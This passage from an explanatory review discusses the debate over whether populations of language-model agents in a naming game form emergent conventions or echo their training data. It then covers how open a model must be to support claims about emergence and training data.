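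The initial probability that the model was exposed to the answer matters as much as the search. For a short Python exercise, 95% is if anything too low, and a failed search would reduce it to 5% only if the search could detect about 99.7% of cases. For a code that someone invented last week, exposure to the exact answer is already very unlikely, so a search adds little. Failed searches are most useful between these extremes, when it is unclear whether the material exists and the search has a good chance of finding it if it does.

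### A dispute about agents that agree on a name

Neither side in a dispute about groups of language models searched any training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in Science Advances in 2025) that such groups spontaneously develop shared conventions. They used the naming game, a long-established way to study how people come to agree on a word without anyone in charge.

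In the main experiment, 24 copies of a model (the agents) played in random pairs. Each agent chose one of ten letters. If the two choices matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise its own points and a list of its last five rounds. The prompt described a two-player game and did not mention a group. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, from 2023 and 2024.

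Every group came to agree on one letter, usually within 15 rounds of play per agent. Groups of up to 200 agents did so too. Flint Ashery and colleagues also reported two less obvious results:

- **Collective bias.** Groups preferred certain letters even when single agents did not. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first round, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 56.3% in their third. The bias came from how they reacted to their history. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, went back to M 84.8% of the time. When the letters were the other way round, it went back to Q only 45.1% of the time.
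- **Tipping points.** A few agents that always played the other letter could overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents.

#### The objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suggest that the models might be reproducing their training data. Social scientists have written a great deal about coordination games, in which players do best by making the same choice. A model that recognises such a game may have learned from this writing that the players are supposed to agree.

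To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that play would settle on a single choice. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the experiment can't distinguish spontaneous coordination from knowledge of the literature. They argued that disguising the game would probably not help, because a model could still recognise its structure. Researchers would need a completely new game or strict control over the training data.

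They also objected that the simulation's code contains a pruning rule. After a match, an agent discards every other word from its list, which makes later matches on the same word more likely.

#### The reply

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) call a convention emergent if it arises from local interactions without a central authority. This is close to the older sense from the study of complex systems, and it does not require anything to be absent from the training data.

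They also argued that recognising the game would not produce the results. They asked the models whether the game was against one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. The advice the models gave Barrie and Törnberg, to stick with the first successful choice, works for two players but not for a group. Suppose two agents agree on F while another two agree on J. If all four keep their letter, an agent from one pair will fail every time it meets an agent from the other. The group can agree only if agents switch letters after failures.

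The literature also contains no prediction of which letter should win. If the models were following a memorized script, they would have no basis for favoring M over Q, and a few agents that always used a different letter would not overturn an established convention.

#### What each side showed

Barrie and Törnberg showed that most of the models could identify the type of game, so this experiment can't support a claim of emergence without exposure. They didn't show that this knowledge produced the results. Their first question invites the model to name a theory, and a model could answer the other two by thinking about the points. A model can also recognise a study without knowing its findings. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language models trading in an experimental market, several leading models named the paper that the experiment came from. When asked how large the price bubble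 in that paper was, they mostly guessed a peak of 100 to 300, but the actual peak was near 1,000.

The pruning objection is weaker. In their paper, Flint Ashery and colleagues describe pruning as part of the mathematical model used for comparison, and report that the language models saw the full list of letters in every round. In their reply, they defend the rule as a standard part of the game but don't clarify how it affected the language models. Whether or not it affected them, a rule that treats all letters alike can't explain a preference for M.

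De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, tested a version in which pruning definitely applied, but only when a language model accepted the word it heard. If π is the probability of accepting a word already on the agent's list and φ that of accepting a new one, their theory predicts agreement in a large group only when

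3π − 2φ > 1

Pruning alone does not guarantee agreement, because agents that accepted words at random would have π = φ = 0.5, which gives 0.5. In the simulations, groups of 150 agents generally agreed, but at very different speeds. A group using one model at its least random setting had still not agreed after 175,000 interactions.

Flint Ashery and colleagues have the stronger argument about group results, and a follow-up by the same team supports it. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 11 pairs of words, again with 24 agents. Choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences. Knowledge of coordination games seems unlikely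 to explain that difference.

In the follow-up, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups without running the model again. The simulations closely matched groups of real models, so the group's behaviour follows from how individual agents react and how they meet. Those reactions came from training, and neither study shows that the training data lacked examples of them. In the original experiment, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a first failure 97.3% of the time. A model could have learned this simple rule from texts about games or worked it out from the points. The rule would also explain why stubborn agents can overturn a convention, so the tipping points rule out a fixed script but leave open that the models learned to adapt during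 training.

Anagnou and Salge (*In Search of Machine Normativity*, 2026) reached a similar view from outside the dispute. They count the agreed name as a norm because agents enforce it with rewards and punishments and because different groups can settle on different names. But they point out that the experimenters supplied the incentive, and that earlier work had already shown that such incentives produce conventions. They also note that the result depends on group size. Flint and colleagues found that above a certain size, a group that agrees always settles on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Above it, the word is no longer a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition, because different groups can't settle on different words.

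Flint Ashery and colleagues showed emergence in the sense they had defined, but their experiment can't establish emergence in another sense, as Barrie and Törnberg showed. Much of the dispute would have been avoided if the original paper's title had used "self-organised" instead of "emergent".

### How open a model has to be

Barrie and Törnberg's demand for control over the training data raises the question of which models can support such claims at all. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, propose that the answer should depend on the claim. They identify three problems with closed models:

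- **Versions change.** On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Companies also withdraw old models, so nobody can repeat the experiments.
- **The product contains more than the model.** It may add hidden instructions, web search or a calculator. An ability that seems to have emerged in the model may belong to one of these.
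- **Users see only text.** They usually can't get the full probabilities or the internal activity that many tests need.

Publishing the weights solves most of these problems but leaves the training data unknown. Applied to emergence, their proposal implies roughly the following requirements.

| Claim | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| This model can do the task | Use of the model, even a closed one |
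| Larger models can do it and smaller ones can't | The weights of models of several sizes |
| The training data contained no examples of it | The data from every stage of training |
| The model learned it from certain texts | The data, and often checkpoints, gradients or retraining |

Other people can check a mathematical proof produced by a closed model, so a closed model is enough to show that AI can produce that proof. But checking the proof doesn't show whether the model's training included proving theorems.

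Michaelov and colleagues want researchers to use open-weight models where they can, and to justify any closed model they use. They provide a checklist that journals and conferences could require, and consider unsupported inferences from closed models valid grounds for rejection. For questions about training data, they recommend models such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, whose developers also publish the data and checkpoints.

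Anagnou and Salge propose two more specific comparisons for groups of agents. The first compares a model before and after post-training to find out which stage produced a tendency. The second compares prompts that assign points with prompts that leave the goal up to the model. In the naming game, the second comparison would separate tendencies the models acquired in training from the effects of the goal the experimenters set. Both comparisons are possible with open-weight models, even without the training data.

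A drawback of strict rules on openness is that the strongest models are closed, and the abilities that people most want to explain often appear in them first. Developers could reduce this problem by searching their own data when someone disputes a claim, but they would need to publish the search terms and the results of a recall test with planted examples. Outsiders could then put a measured value of r into Bayes' rule without seeing the data, though they would have to trust the company to report it honestly.
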